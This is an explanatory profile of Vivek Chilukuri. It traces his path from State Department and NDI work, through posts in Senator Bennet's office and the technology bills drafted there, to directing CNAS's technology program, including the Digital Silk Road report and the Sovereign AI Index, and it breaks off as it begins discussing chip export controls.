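# Vivek Chilukuri: from US Senate staffer to director of the CNAS technology program

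## Who is Vivek Chilukuri, and what came before the Senate?

Vivek Chilukuri is an American technology policy specialist who directs the Technology and National Security Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Chilukuri works mainly on artificial intelligence and on the competition between the United States and China to supply technology to other countries. Before joining CNAS in October 2023, Chilukuri spent more than six years as an aide to Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado. Chilukuri had earlier worked at the State Department and at an organisation that supports democratic institutions abroad.

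A think tank researches public policy and tries to influence it from outside government. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, both former Pentagon officials, founded CNAS in 2007, and its researchers concentrate on defense and foreign policy. When CNAS (2023) announced Chilukuri's appointment, its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, described the mission as "developing bipartisan policies to sustain U.S. technology leadership". This fairly describes the program Chilukuri runs, though CNAS as a whole covers more.

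CNAS divides its research into programs, including one on the Indo-Pacific and one on technology. The technology program covers AI, biotechnology, defense technology and digital freedom, among other subjects, and tries to bring technologists and policymakers together. The director of a program like this is partly a manager, who chooses what the team will study, edits its reports, raises money and explains its findings to officials and reporters. Chilukuri is also a senior fellow, a think tank's title for an established researcher who publishes under their own name.

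A few terms come up often in this work. Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods and technology abroad. AI chips are processors specialized for training and running large AI models, and the United States has put them under export controls. An open-weight model is an AI model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. AI sovereignty is a country's wish to develop, deploy and govern AI on its own terms, though governments define it differently. A government that wants sovereignty may favor an open-weight model because no foreign company can switch it off, but it may still need an American export license for the chips to run it on.

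### The career in dates

CNAS's *Vivek Chilukuri*, the biography on the think tank's website, lists Chilukuri's degrees and jobs but gives no years. Stanford Law School's *Vivek Chilukuri*, written for a conference, and the French-American Foundation's *Vivek Chilukuri* repeat CNAS's text almost word for word, so the three are effectively one source, Chilukuri's employer.

The company LegiStorm publishes Senate payroll records online in half-year blocks. Its page *Sen. Michael Bennet (D-Colorado)* lists Chilukuri as a speechwriter from October 2017. Chilukuri's post on X about the move to CNAS, quoted by the Indian American news site The American Bazaar, began "After 6+ years on the Hill".

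| When | Post or degree | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No date | BA in international studies, University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | CNAS |
| No date | Master's in public policy, Harvard Kennedy School | CNAS |
| No date | Program officer, Middle East and North Africa team, National Democratic Institute | CNAS |
| No date | Policy advisor to the under secretary of state for civilian security, democracy and human rights | CNAS |
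| October 2017 to March 2018 | Speechwriter to Senator Bennet | LegiStorm |
| October 2018 to March 2019 | Senior policy adviser and speechwriter | LegiStorm |
| October 2021 to March 2022 | Senior policy adviser and speechwriter | LegiStorm |
| April to September 2022 | Deputy chief of staff | LegiStorm |
| April 1 to August 1, 2023 | Deputy chief of staff | LegiStorm |
| October 2023 to the present | Senior fellow and program director, CNAS | CNAS |

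The order of the undated rows is partly a guess. CNAS lists the State Department job before the one at the National Democratic Institute, and such biographies usually run backwards in time, so the Institute job probably came first. The Harvard degree could have come before, between or after the two jobs.

Chilukuri's last day on the Senate payroll was August 1, 2023. If "6+ years" means continuous work for Bennet, Chilukuri had started by the summer of 2017, a few months before the October 2017 entry.

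CNAS says Chilukuri also served as legislative director, the aide who runs a senator's policy team and oversees the senator's bills, but none of the payroll entries in the table has that title. Another aide held the job until August 6, 2022, according to LegiStorm, and a third person had it by April 2023. Chilukuri most likely held it between them, but this is an inference, and LegiStorm warns that it has found occasional errors in both the official payroll and its own transcription.

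Chilukuri held all of these Senate jobs in Bennet's personal office, the staff who work for one senator. LegiStorm leaves committee aides out of these lists. The biographies mention in the same sentence that Bennet sits on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, so a quick reader could mistake Chilukuri for one of the committee's investigators. Committees hire separately, and their employees work on the committee's subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* put the average at 46 employees for a Senate committee.

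A senator's personal office handles every subject that reaches the senator, as well as home-state matters. The Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions* sorts its jobs into administrative work, legislation, communications and constituent services, and notes that titles vary because each office decides its own structure. Bennet's payroll for the winter of 2017–18 lists 49 names. Many were constituent advocates or regional representatives, and one, Chilukuri, was a speechwriter. The Congressional Research Service describes short career ladders in such offices, where staff may take on substantial responsibility early. Chilukuri went from speechwriter to deputy chief of staff in about five years.

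### Chapel Hill and Harvard

Chilukuri studied international studies at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) as a Robertson Scholar, on a scholarship that UNC shares with Duke University. According to *Robertson Scholars Leadership Program announces new class of 2027 matriculates*, an article in UNC's student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, the scholarship covers full tuition, room, board and mandatory fees for four years and provides funding for three summers. Scholars at UNC must take five courses at Duke, as well as a colloquium in their first year and a capstone course in their last.

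The Robertson Scholars Leadership Program includes a "campus switch" between the two universities and a community summer after the first year. Scholars must keep a grade average of at least 3.0 in the first year and 3.3 after that. These are recent terms and may have been different when Chilukuri held the award.

Chilukuri's second degree is a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, a professional qualification for people going into government and related organisations. Students learn economics, statistics and political analysis and apply them to policy problems. Neither degree is in a technical field. The biographies don't give graduation years. They also list no student writing, so there is no early signed work to show what Chilukuri thought about technology or other subjects before the Senate.

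### Democracy programs in the Middle East and North Africa

The National Democratic Institute (NDI) is a nonprofit that works with local partners abroad to strengthen political parties and civic groups, safeguard elections and make governments more accountable. The National Democratic Institute (2016) says it was founded in 1983 and calls itself nonpartisan and nongovernmental. But NDI is loosely associated with the Democratic Party, as its sister body, the International Republican Institute, is with the Republicans, and much of its money has historically come from the US government.

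At NDI, Chilukuri worked as a program officer covering the Middle East and North Africa. Leslie Campbell took charge of that region in 1996 and built up the program considerably. NDI's profile *Leslie Campbell* describes offices and programs across the Arab world that support political, civic and governance reform. The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010, changed the work. According to NDI's profile *Jeffrey England*, England, who later became the region's director, ran the response in North Africa from a post covering Morocco and Algeria until NDI opened offices in Tunisia and Libya.

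The biographies give no dates for the job, so it is unclear whether Chilukuri was there for any of this. They also don't name a country or a project. A program officer at an organisation like NDI typically looks after a group of projects from headquarters, drafting proposals, watching budgets, supporting field staff and reporting to funders. The post is junior or mid-level and involves a lot of writing, which may have been useful preparation for speechwriting.

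### The State Department, and the word "counterterrorism"

At the State Department, Chilukuri was a policy advisor to the under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights. Under secretaries rank just below the secretary of state and the deputy secretaries, and each supervises a group of bureaus. In the mid-2010s, this under secretary's portfolio included human rights, refugees, foreign police and courts, conflict prevention, and counterterrorism. A policy advisor in such an office reads what the bureaus send up, prepares the under secretary for meetings and trips, and often drafts remarks.

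The official biographies give only the job title. Chilukuri was a guest in 2026 on TechSurge, a podcast from the venture capital firm Celesta Capital, and the episode notes describe more specifically a move from "counter-terrorism work" at State to technology policy in the Senate. CNAS's *The U.S.–China Deep Tech Arms Race* (2026), posted on May 21, has the same sentence, but it reprints the podcast's blurb, so it adds little confirmation except that Chilukuri's employer was willing to publish the description.

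The description is still plausible. Sarah Sewall, who became under secretary on February 20, 2014, spoke about a more preventive approach to violent extremism in a counterterrorism lecture series at the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy. This approach included addressing the conditions that help armed groups recruit as well as pursuing their members. An advisor from democracy programs in the Arab world would have suited that agenda well. If Chilukuri went straight from the State Department to the Senate in 2017, he probably did most of his work there under Sewall. But the biographies do not name the under secretary, and there may have been a gap between the two jobs.

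### The turn to technology

Chilukuri does not seem to have explained in print how someone with this background came to specialise in AI and chips. TechSurge published no transcript of its conversation with Chilukuri, only a list of topics with their times. The list reaches "Wake-Up Calls: Chips & 5G", about Washington's wake-up calls, at just over two minutes and stays on policy to the end. In the 2023 post on X, Chilukuri wrote of joining a team that studies what AI, quantum technology and biotechnology mean for US security, and of being "excited to dig in", but did not explain where the interest came from.

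Chilukuri's job titles suggest that he probably moved into technology policy while working in the Senate. He joined Bennet's office as a speechwriter, and the payroll listed him as a "senior policy adviser" by the winter of 2018–19. The payroll does not specify a subject, but CNAS's 2023 announcement calls the post "senior policy advisor for technology and democracy". Democracy was the subject of both his earlier jobs, and it seems to have led him to technology. The two subjects overlapped a great deal in Congress in those years, as members argued about Russian interference on social media and the power of the big platforms. A staffer who knew about elections and civic institutions could contribute to those debates without any training in engineering.

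Chilukuri's biographies now pair technology with democracy less consistently. The Stanford Law School and French-American Foundation biographies still say his research touches on "technology, democracy, and geopolitics". CNAS's current page shortens his old Senate title to "senior policy advisor for technology". It lists his research interests as American leadership in AI, quantum and biotechnology, competition with China in emerging markets, the security of digital infrastructure, and Congress.

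## What did Chilukuri do in Senator Michael Bennet's office?

Chilukuri began as Bennet's speechwriter, became an adviser on technology and democracy, and from the spring of 2022 helped run the office. In the same years, Bennet proposed a federal agency to regulate digital platforms, an office to compare American technology with that of rivals such as China, and a $40 billion broadband fund. Only the broadband money became law.

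### The four posts

CNAS lists four titles for Chilukuri's Senate years: chief speechwriter, senior policy advisor for technology and democracy, deputy chief of staff, and legislative director.

LegiStorm's payroll for the winter of 2017–18 lists Chilukuri as the office's only "Speechwriter", so Chilukuri was not leading a team of writers, at least at first. A speechwriter drafts what a senator will say on the Senate floor, at hearings and at public events, and has to know the senator's positions well enough to write in the senator's voice.

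A senior policy advisor follows a subject for the senator. The advisor meets companies, campaigners, academics and officials, recommends positions and works out what a bill should do. For several years, Chilukuri did this work and also wrote speeches. Someone else had probably taken over the speeches by the end of September 2022, when a deputy press secretary and speechwriter joined the payroll.

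A deputy chief of staff is second in command and helps manage the staff, the budget and the senator's priorities. When Chilukuri took the job, the chief of staff post was vacant. The previous chief had left the payroll in December 2021, and the congressional directory from the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2022) still listed the post as vacant in October 2022. Bennet filled it that December, according to *Bennet Announces Neil Kornze as New Chief of Staff* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2022). Chilukuri may have had more authority during the vacancy than his title suggests, but no public record shows how the office divided the chief's duties. By April 2023, LegiStorm listed three deputy chiefs of staff, including Chilukuri.

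A legislative director decides which bills get the policy staff's time and negotiates with other offices. Chilukuri probably held this post briefly, between August 2022 and April 2023. The October 2022 directory still lists the previous legislative director, who had left the payroll in August, so the entry was probably out of date and doesn't help establish when Chilukuri held the post.

Pay gives a rough idea of how these jobs rank. According to the U.S. Senate (2024), a speechwriter earns about $90,000 a year, close to a legislative assistant's pay. A legislative director earns about $169,000, a deputy chief of staff about $185,000, and a chief of staff $202,000.

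### Who writes a senator's bill?

When Chilukuri joined CNAS in 2023, the think tank said he had played an "integral role in crafting legislation" on technology competitiveness, the governance of digital platforms and AI, and broadband. CNAS's current biography lists the same three areas but says only that he "worked on" the legislation. The change may be stylistic, since press releases about new hires tend to be generous, but the weaker wording is safer. Both versions name only one measure, the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of 2021, for broadband, and neither names a bill that Bennet introduced.

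The measures below are the work of Bennet's office, and Chilukuri's share in each has to be inferred. Only senators can introduce a Senate bill, and only their names go on it. Their aides work out the substance, lawyers in the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn it into statutory language, and the cosponsors' aides ask for changes. Outside groups also contribute. In the winter of 2021–22, Bennet's payroll also included three other senior policy advisers and a legislative counsel, any of whom could have worked on a technology bill.

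### The Digital Platform Commission Act

Bennet introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act on May 12, 2022. It would have created a federal agency to regulate digital platforms such as social networks, search engines and online marketplaces. In a later Senate speech, excerpted in the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023), he described the proposed agency as "an FCC for digital platforms". The FCC, or Federal Communications Commission, regulates broadcasting and telecommunications.

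The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already oversee digital platforms. But according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), they lack technical staff, must oversee the whole economy and can only react to individual cases. Bennet therefore wanted Congress to create an expert agency that could write rules in advance, as it had done for food and drugs in 1906 and for communications in 1934.

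The bill built on other people's work, whatever Chilukuri contributed to it. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, traces its concepts to a 2019 book by Harold Feld, the group's senior vice president, and to lobbying by several of Feld's colleagues.

The president would appoint five commissioners to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The commission could make rules, hold hearings, investigate companies and fine them. A platform's fines in any year could not exceed 15 percent of its global revenue from the year before, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024). The commission's budget would start at $100 million and grow to $500 million in the fifth year.

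A Code Council of 18 members would propose standards to the commission. Six would come from the platforms, six from public interest groups and universities, and six from technical fields. The council would have between six months and a year to vote on a proposal, and its recommendations would become binding only if the commission approved them. *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (Hendrix, 2022), an early walk-through of the 63-page bill, also describes a research office with at least 20 employees and a pilot program to give vetted academics access to platform data.

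The strictest provisions concerned "systemically important" platforms. The commission would have to give this label to any platform that was open to the public, had significant user engagement, operated mainly across state or national borders and had a large economic, social or political effect on the country. It would then decide whether to write special rules for these companies, such as requiring them to let users move their data to a rival service, exchange data with other services, or publish assessments of the harmful content they spread.

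The bill would also have required systemically important platforms to notify the commission of large acquisitions, and the commission could have advised the FTC and the Justice Department on them. Under U.S. Congress' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), those agencies could have rejected a deal on that advice even if it broke no antitrust law. This would have been a considerable change, because American merger control is based on harm to competition.

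The timing is some evidence that Chilukuri was involved. The bill appeared about six weeks after Chilukuri became deputy chief of staff, but a text of that length usually takes months to prepare. Most of the work probably took place while Chilukuri was the office's adviser on technology and democracy, a role that closely matched the bill's subject. If Chilukuri played a large part in any of Bennet's bills, it was most likely this one.

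### What the 2023 version added on AI

Bennet reintroduced the bill as S. 1671 on May 18, 2023. Its cosponsor was Peter Welch of Vermont, who had introduced the House version a year earlier, before moving to the Senate. Two days before the reintroduction, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had told a Senate hearing that he would welcome a new agency for AI. Axios reported that the hearing had given Bennet's idea some momentum.

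The 2022 bill already covered AI, but mainly as the software that decides which posts, advertisements or search results people see. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024), the 2023 bill widened the definition of an "algorithmic process" to include making decisions and generating content. It also expanded the definition of a digital platform to include services that offer mostly machine-generated content directly to consumers, which would probably have covered a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

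The new version also added a finding that generative AI could magnify the harms platforms already caused. It would have the commission consider rules for auditing and explaining the largest platforms' algorithms, and those platforms would have to address harm from their algorithms in their public risk assessments. The commission would also have to write a design code for services used by children and develop standards for checking users' ages.

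It was still a platform bill. It regulated services once the public could use them, and the summary lists no requirement to test or license an AI model before release.

### Objections, and what became of the bill

Marshall Van Alstyne, an information systems professor at Boston University, liked the idea of more oversight but doubted that a government body could match the industry's spending. In TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms*, he suggested making companies more transparent so that competitors could spot and report one another's misconduct. The bill went some way towards this by letting anyone who claimed that a platform had harmed them, presumably including a rival company, complain to the commission or sue. But the worry about resources is fair, because even $500 million a year is little compared with what the largest platforms can spend on lawyers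 and engineers.

Others asked why Congress didn't simply strengthen antitrust law. A spokesperson for Bennet told TechTarget that the senator supported antitrust reform, but that it would do nothing about biased algorithms, addictive design or harmful content.

The provisions on harmful content were also the most open to attack. The conservative outlet TheBlaze's *Democrats seek to create new federal agency* described the 2023 version as a plan to regulate speech and behavior online. The sponsors could reply that the bill included a finding that regulation should be consistent with the First Amendment, and that its content provisions mostly required disclosure. But the bill's list of definitions did not include "harmful content", so the commissioners would have had to decide what it meant. A critic could reasonably object to leaving that decision to political appointees.

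The 2022 bill and its successor both died in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4201* and *US SB1671*. Axios had predicted that a new agency would be hard to sell to Republicans, and neither Senate bill had a Republican sponsor.

Bennet kept pressing the idea after Chilukuri left the office that summer. In a September letter to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, Bennet (2023) argued that AI called for a new federal agency. He sent a second letter in January 2024, this time with a Republican signature. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren had introduced a similar bill, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024). The proposal had some support across party lines, but not enough to pass either bill.

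### Comparing American technology with China's

Bennet's main competitiveness bill was much smaller. It would have set up an Office of Global Competition Analysis to assess how the United States compares with other countries in important technologies. Bennet first proposed it as the American Technology Leadership Act in June 2022, with Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ben Sasse, a Republican. All three sat on the Intelligence Committee, and *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2022) mentions a plan to attach the bill to that year's intelligence authorization. A senator's personal aides often work on such bills.

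A year later, Bennet brought the proposal back as the Global Technology Leadership Act, with Warner and the Republican Todd Young. The Pentagon compares American ships, tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *The Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023), nobody in government did the same for AI or quantum computing. Bennet and Young were still arguing for the bill in January 2024. Young told Government Executive (2024) that members of Congress had no single place to go for such information. Bill Sponsor's *Global Technology Leadership Act* records no vote on the bill in either chamber.

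Bennet introduced two more AI oversight bills in the spring of 2023, both aimed at the government's own use of technology. The ASSESS AI Act would have created a task force to review federal AI policy and recommend changes. The Oversee Emerging Technology Act would have required federal agencies to appoint a senior official to advise on new technologies. Chilukuri was deputy chief of staff by then and may have mostly supervised this work rather than doing it himself.

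### Broadband

The broadband proposal fared better. In June 2021, Bennet introduced the BRIDGE Act with Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2021), the bill would give states, tribal governments, territories and the District of Columbia $40 billion in flexible funding to build fast networks.

TechFreedom, a think tank generally wary of regulation, objected that the federal government had not yet spent the broadband money it already had. Its *Senate's BRIDGE Act* (2021) cites a Federal Communications Commission program that had committed $9.2 billion. King and industry groups also disagreed over who should control the new funds. The Benton Institute's *Lawmakers and industry groups disagree over plans for broadband funding* reports that King wanted $40 billion to go to the states, while telephone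 and cable associations wanted to direct the money to areas without broadband and create a permanent subsidy.

The senators largely got what they wanted. The Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of November 2021 provided $65 billion for broadband, including $42.5 billion for grants to states through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2022) described this program as "based on" the BRIDGE Act. The claim is believable because the amount and the route through the states closely match the earlier bill, and Portman was the lead Republican negotiator on the infrastructure package. Still, it is a sponsor's account of its own success, and many people helped shape the law.

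Chilukuri was a senior policy adviser and speechwriter when the infrastructure law passed. CNAS could therefore be crediting him for work on the broadband policy, the speeches promoting it, or both.

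## What has Chilukuri done as director of the CNAS technology program?

Since joining CNAS, Chilukuri has published mostly on which country's technology the rest of the world will use. His two largest projects, both done with colleagues, are a study of how China sells digital infrastructure abroad and an index of other governments' attempts to build their own AI. Other researchers wrote most of the program's reports on AI risks, chips and biotechnology.

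### The appointment

CNAS announced Chilukuri's appointment on October 18, 2023. Fontaine, the chief executive, cited government experience as the reason, calling Chilukuri a "trusted policy expert, both on Capitol Hill and in the State Department", and did not mention research. Senate aides rarely publish under their own names, so CNAS was presumably hiring for knowledge of how Washington works.

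The announcement did not name a predecessor. Paul Scharre, one of CNAS's best-known writers on military AI, once ran the program, and CNAS (2021) named Martijn Rasser the program's director in August 2021. It is unclear whether Rasser still had the job when Chilukuri arrived two years later. The same announcement made Sarah Sewall, Chilukuri's probable boss at the State Department, a co-chair of CNAS's task force on AI. There is no evidence that this appointment was connected to Chilukuri's hiring.

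### A narrower remit

In 2023, CNAS listed the program's subjects as AI, technology strategy, biotechnology, defense technology, critical digital technology and digital freedom. By the summer of 2025, it had cut the list to AI, biotechnology and quantum information science, along with research on digital infrastructure abroad. The infrastructure research probably still covers digital freedom, since CNAS wants the infrastructure to be "rights-respecting". The program's stated purpose also changed, from exploring the policy challenges of new technologies in 2023 to "secure America's edge" in them while managing risks to security and democratic values, according to the description in *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025).

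Chilukuri's own biography shifted its emphasis in a similar way, from democracy towards American leadership and competition with China. The 2024 version began with the "responsible development and deployment" of AI, a phrase missing from the current CNAS page. The author note in an October 2025 report still used the word "responsible", so the change of president in January 2025 may not explain the edit. CNAS has not explained the new text, and it is safest to treat it as a change of wording.

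Much of the program's work is on AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes a project to advise governments on AI policy, including the national security risks of advanced models. CNAS (2025) announced three hires for this project in December, including Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology. In November 2026, CNAS opened an AI Policy Lab, which it called a major expansion of its AI work.

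### Countering the Digital Silk Road

The Digital Silk Road is China's effort to supply other countries with networks, data centers and other digital technology. Beijing announced it in 2015 as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, its program to build roads, ports and other infrastructure abroad. For the tenth anniversary of the Digital Silk Road, CNAS studied how well it had worked and what the United States and its allies could offer instead.

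*Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025) draws on 18 months of research and more than 40 interviews with officials, academics, campaigners, start-ups and telecom companies. Chilukuri's co-author, Ruby Scanlon, is a research associate in the program who previously worked at the Justice Department on its antitrust case against Google. They chose Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, four large markets where Chinese and American companies compete. They visited each country and published a case study on it before the final report.

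Forty interviews across four countries and Washington can show how people in these markets think about a purchase, but not how common each view is. CNAS chose the countries for their strategic importance, so they are not a representative sample of the developing world.

Chilukuri and Scanlon describe the Digital Silk Road as something the Chinese state enables rather than directs through a master plan. In their account, companies such as Huawei and Alibaba do the selling, and government support at home helps them undercut their rivals. Chinese officials now rarely use the name, partly because the Belt and Road Initiative met a backlash abroad. Chilukuri and Scanlon think the Digital Silk Road has largely disappeared from sight because its aims became part of China's ordinary policy, not because it failed.

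That conclusion is hard to test, because a more visible initiative would also have looked like success. The numbers on individual companies are firmer. Huawei operates in more than 170 countries and earned nearly $50 billion abroad in 2024, or 41 percent of its revenue. It spent $25 billion on research and development that year, over 20 percent of revenue, compared with about 8 percent at Apple, 12 percent at Microsoft and 14 percent at Google. Chilukuri and Scanlon argue that foreign sales help pay for this research, which helps China catch up in areas such as AI chips. This is plausible, though Huawei still earns most of its revenue in China, and the American companies are so much larger that a smaller percentage still funds a lot of research.

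The paper also warns about spying and sabotage, the spread of surveillance, and lost sales for American and allied companies. At least 80 countries have adopted Chinese surveillance technology. In 2018, staff at the African Union discovered that its headquarters, which Chinese firms had built and equipped, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for more than five years. Yet some officials in the countries CNAS visited told the researchers, "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had also made Washington's warnings less convincing.

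Chilukuri and Scanlon consider stopping all Chinese technology exports neither possible nor desirable, so they would concentrate on a few important countries and six kinds of technology: undersea cables, mobile networks, low-orbit satellites, data centers and cloud services, AI, and "smart city" systems that manage things like traffic and public safety. The United States and its allies already do well in several of these. American companies have 70 percent of the world cloud market, and American or allied companies built more than 90 percent of the undersea cable network.

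What the authors think is missing is money and organisation. The G7 countries promised $600 billion for infrastructure in developing countries, but the United States had mobilized only about a tenth of that amount. The main recommendations are therefore about American institutions:

- The White House would write a strategy that ranks countries and technologies by importance, and set up a council to coordinate the agencies involved.
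- A new U.S. Partnership Agency would combine several bodies that finance or promote American business abroad.
- If Congress preferred to keep the existing bodies, it would quadruple the lending authority of the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in developing countries, to $240 billion. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods, would put at least half its lending into competing with China and promoting advanced technology.
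- The State Department would train a first group of Foreign Technology Officers, and embassies would find out when local networks were due for replacement so that American and allied companies could prepare bids.

Another proposal would let governments apply for a technology partnership with the United States. One possible condition is that they remove digital infrastructure linked to China. This conflicts with the interviews, because a government that does not mind Chinese eavesdropping has little reason to remove a working network unless the American offer is very generous. The report's advice on chips and AI exports is part of Chilukuri's wider arguments on those subjects.

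### How the Sovereign AI Index counts projects

On April 20, 2026, Chilukuri published the Sovereign AI Index with Scanlon and Pablo Chavez, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. The index is about countries that want to depend less on foreign suppliers, whereas the Digital Silk Road study was about countries choosing between them. The index leaves out the United States and China, the two countries that others worry about depending on.

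Because many governments use the word "sovereign" loosely, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology document, sets three main tests for which projects to include. First, the government must have made both a documented commitment, such as a contract or a law, and a real contribution, such as money, land or computing time. A minister's endorsement does not count. Second, the project must have an explicit national aim related to security, the economy, or language and culture. Third, it must involve a substantial investment in AI itself. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

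When governments do not publish budgets for individual projects, as many don't, the researchers look for evidence that a project receives public money or resources, and judge its size from measures such as the number of chips. They accept having two standards of evidence because a strict budget rule would leave out countries that disclose little. Projects must also date from December 2022 or later, just after the release of ChatGPT, or have received new AI investment since then. A contract to buy ready-made AI software does not qualify.

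The researchers sort projects into infrastructure, models and data, and count a project in every category it fits. Infrastructure includes data centers and programs that give local users access to computing power. Model projects train a new model or adapt an existing one, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on local data). Data projects build national datasets or systems for sharing them.

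### What the index found

The first edition listed 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language model projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) looked at how governments were building these language models. Forty projects disclosed their approach: 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. So 23 projects built on open weights, or 58 percent of those that disclosed an approach. Across all 50, the share is between 46 and 66 percent, depending on what the other ten did.

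Some projects used several base models, and Chavez counted 36 uses in all. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, the French company Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. American models made up nearly two-thirds of the total. Governments had released the weights from 43 of the 50 projects or promised to.

CNAS updated the index in August 2026.

| | First edition | August 2026 update |
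|---|---|---|
| Data current as of | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Projects | 139 | 184 |
| Places covered | 56 jurisdictions | 67 countries and the EU |
| Model projects | 50 | About 63 |
| Model projects with a disclosed base model | 23 | 25 |
| Of these, projects using Llama | 14 | 14 |

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 41 new projects in the first half of the year. The total rose by 45, presumably because the researchers also added a few older projects they had missed. Ten countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, appeared for the first time, and all have low or middle incomes. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the new projects.

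Few of these projects are independent of foreign technology. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Governments that build their own data centers to avoid American cloud companies usually still use American chips in them. The Digital Silk Road study had warned about dependence on China, but most of the dependence the index found in AI was on the United States.

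### What the count cannot show

A count of projects gives Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion, the same weight as a small language model that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Disclosed spending is much more uneven, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of it. But those sums combine announced plans with money already spent, so they do not show how much computing power anyone has built.

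The index includes projects that governments have only announced, some of which will never open. For those that do, it records the hardware and the license but not how many people use the system or how well it works. It may also be missing projects that governments did not describe in English or in an easily translated source.

The figures on foreign partners need particular care. Under the methodology, a company counts as a partner if a project depends on its technology, even if the two have no agreement, so a "partner" may be only a supplier. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after the first edition. This could mean that countries are becoming more self-reliant, or only that they are disclosing less about their suppliers.

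The figures for models trained from scratch also differ. The index page lists 21, about a third of the model projects, while the article published with the update puts the share at about 40 percent. The two figures may be based on different definitions.

### What Chilukuri wrote, and what colleagues wrote

Chilukuri and Scanlon wrote the final Digital Silk Road report and the studies of Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Brazil study appears on the website of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, under the name of Bill Drexel, a former CNAS colleague. Chilukuri also helped write CNAS's March 2025 advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan. Chilukuri publishes alone less often. One example listed by CNAS is a March 2024 article in Nikkei Asia urging Indo-Pacific countries to pay more attention to cybersecurity.

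CNAS's website can give Chilukuri too much credit. Its list of publications puts "By Vivek Chilukuri" under *Saudi Arabia, Rich with Oil, Wants to Be Known as the A.I. Exporter*, which appears to be a news story that quotes Chilukuri. The home page likewise puts "By Stacie Pettyjohn" under a story about humanoid robots, though Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program, is only a source in it.

Chilukuri's colleagues cover much of the program's best-known subject matter. Janet Egan wrote the 2025 report on computing power and national security, and thanked Chilukuri for comments on a draft. Egan and Spencer Michaels wrote a later report on preparing for AI risks. Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote about AI and biological weapons, and Remler has written on the security threat from Chinese AI. As director, Chilukuri probably helped choose or shape some of this work, but CNAS takes no institutional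 positions, and the conclusions are the authors' own.

### Who pays for the research?

The Smith Richardson Foundation, which supports research on foreign and domestic policy, funded the Digital Silk Road project. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, paid for Egan's report. CNAS as a whole has long taken money from defense contractors and technology companies, which have a direct interest in what the US government buys, subsidizes or restricts.

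The usual worry about such funding is that researchers will avoid conclusions that might lose them the next grant. In its reports, CNAS promises "strict intellectual independence" and sole editorial control over its work. It also says that it does not lobby, accepts foreign money only for genuine research and similar activities, and publishes the names of all its donors every year. Each of the two reports does at least name its funders.

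These rules deal with what researchers conclude, but they do less to limit donors' influence over which questions get studied, because a donor can pay for a project on a subject it cares about. Companies can also take part without giving money. The panel at CNAS's launch of the Digital Silk Road report included Nvidia's head of policy for government affairs, and Nvidia would gain from the report's call to sell more American technology abroad. That does not show that Nvidia influenced the report, but it is a reason to compare the report's recommendations with those of people who have less of a financial interest.

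## What does Chilukuri argue about chip export controls and AI exports?

Chilukuri supports export controls on AI chips but expects little from them on their own. Chilukuri argues that the United States can delay China but not stop it, so it also has to strengthen its own industry and sell technology abroad on terms that other countries will accept. Chilukuri made the case for controls in a short statement in 2023, and most of the later signed work is about selling technology abroad.

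### The statement of October 2023

The Commerce Department put its first broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later. CNAS (2023) published reactions from seven of its researchers on October 17, a day before it announced Chilukuri's appointment.

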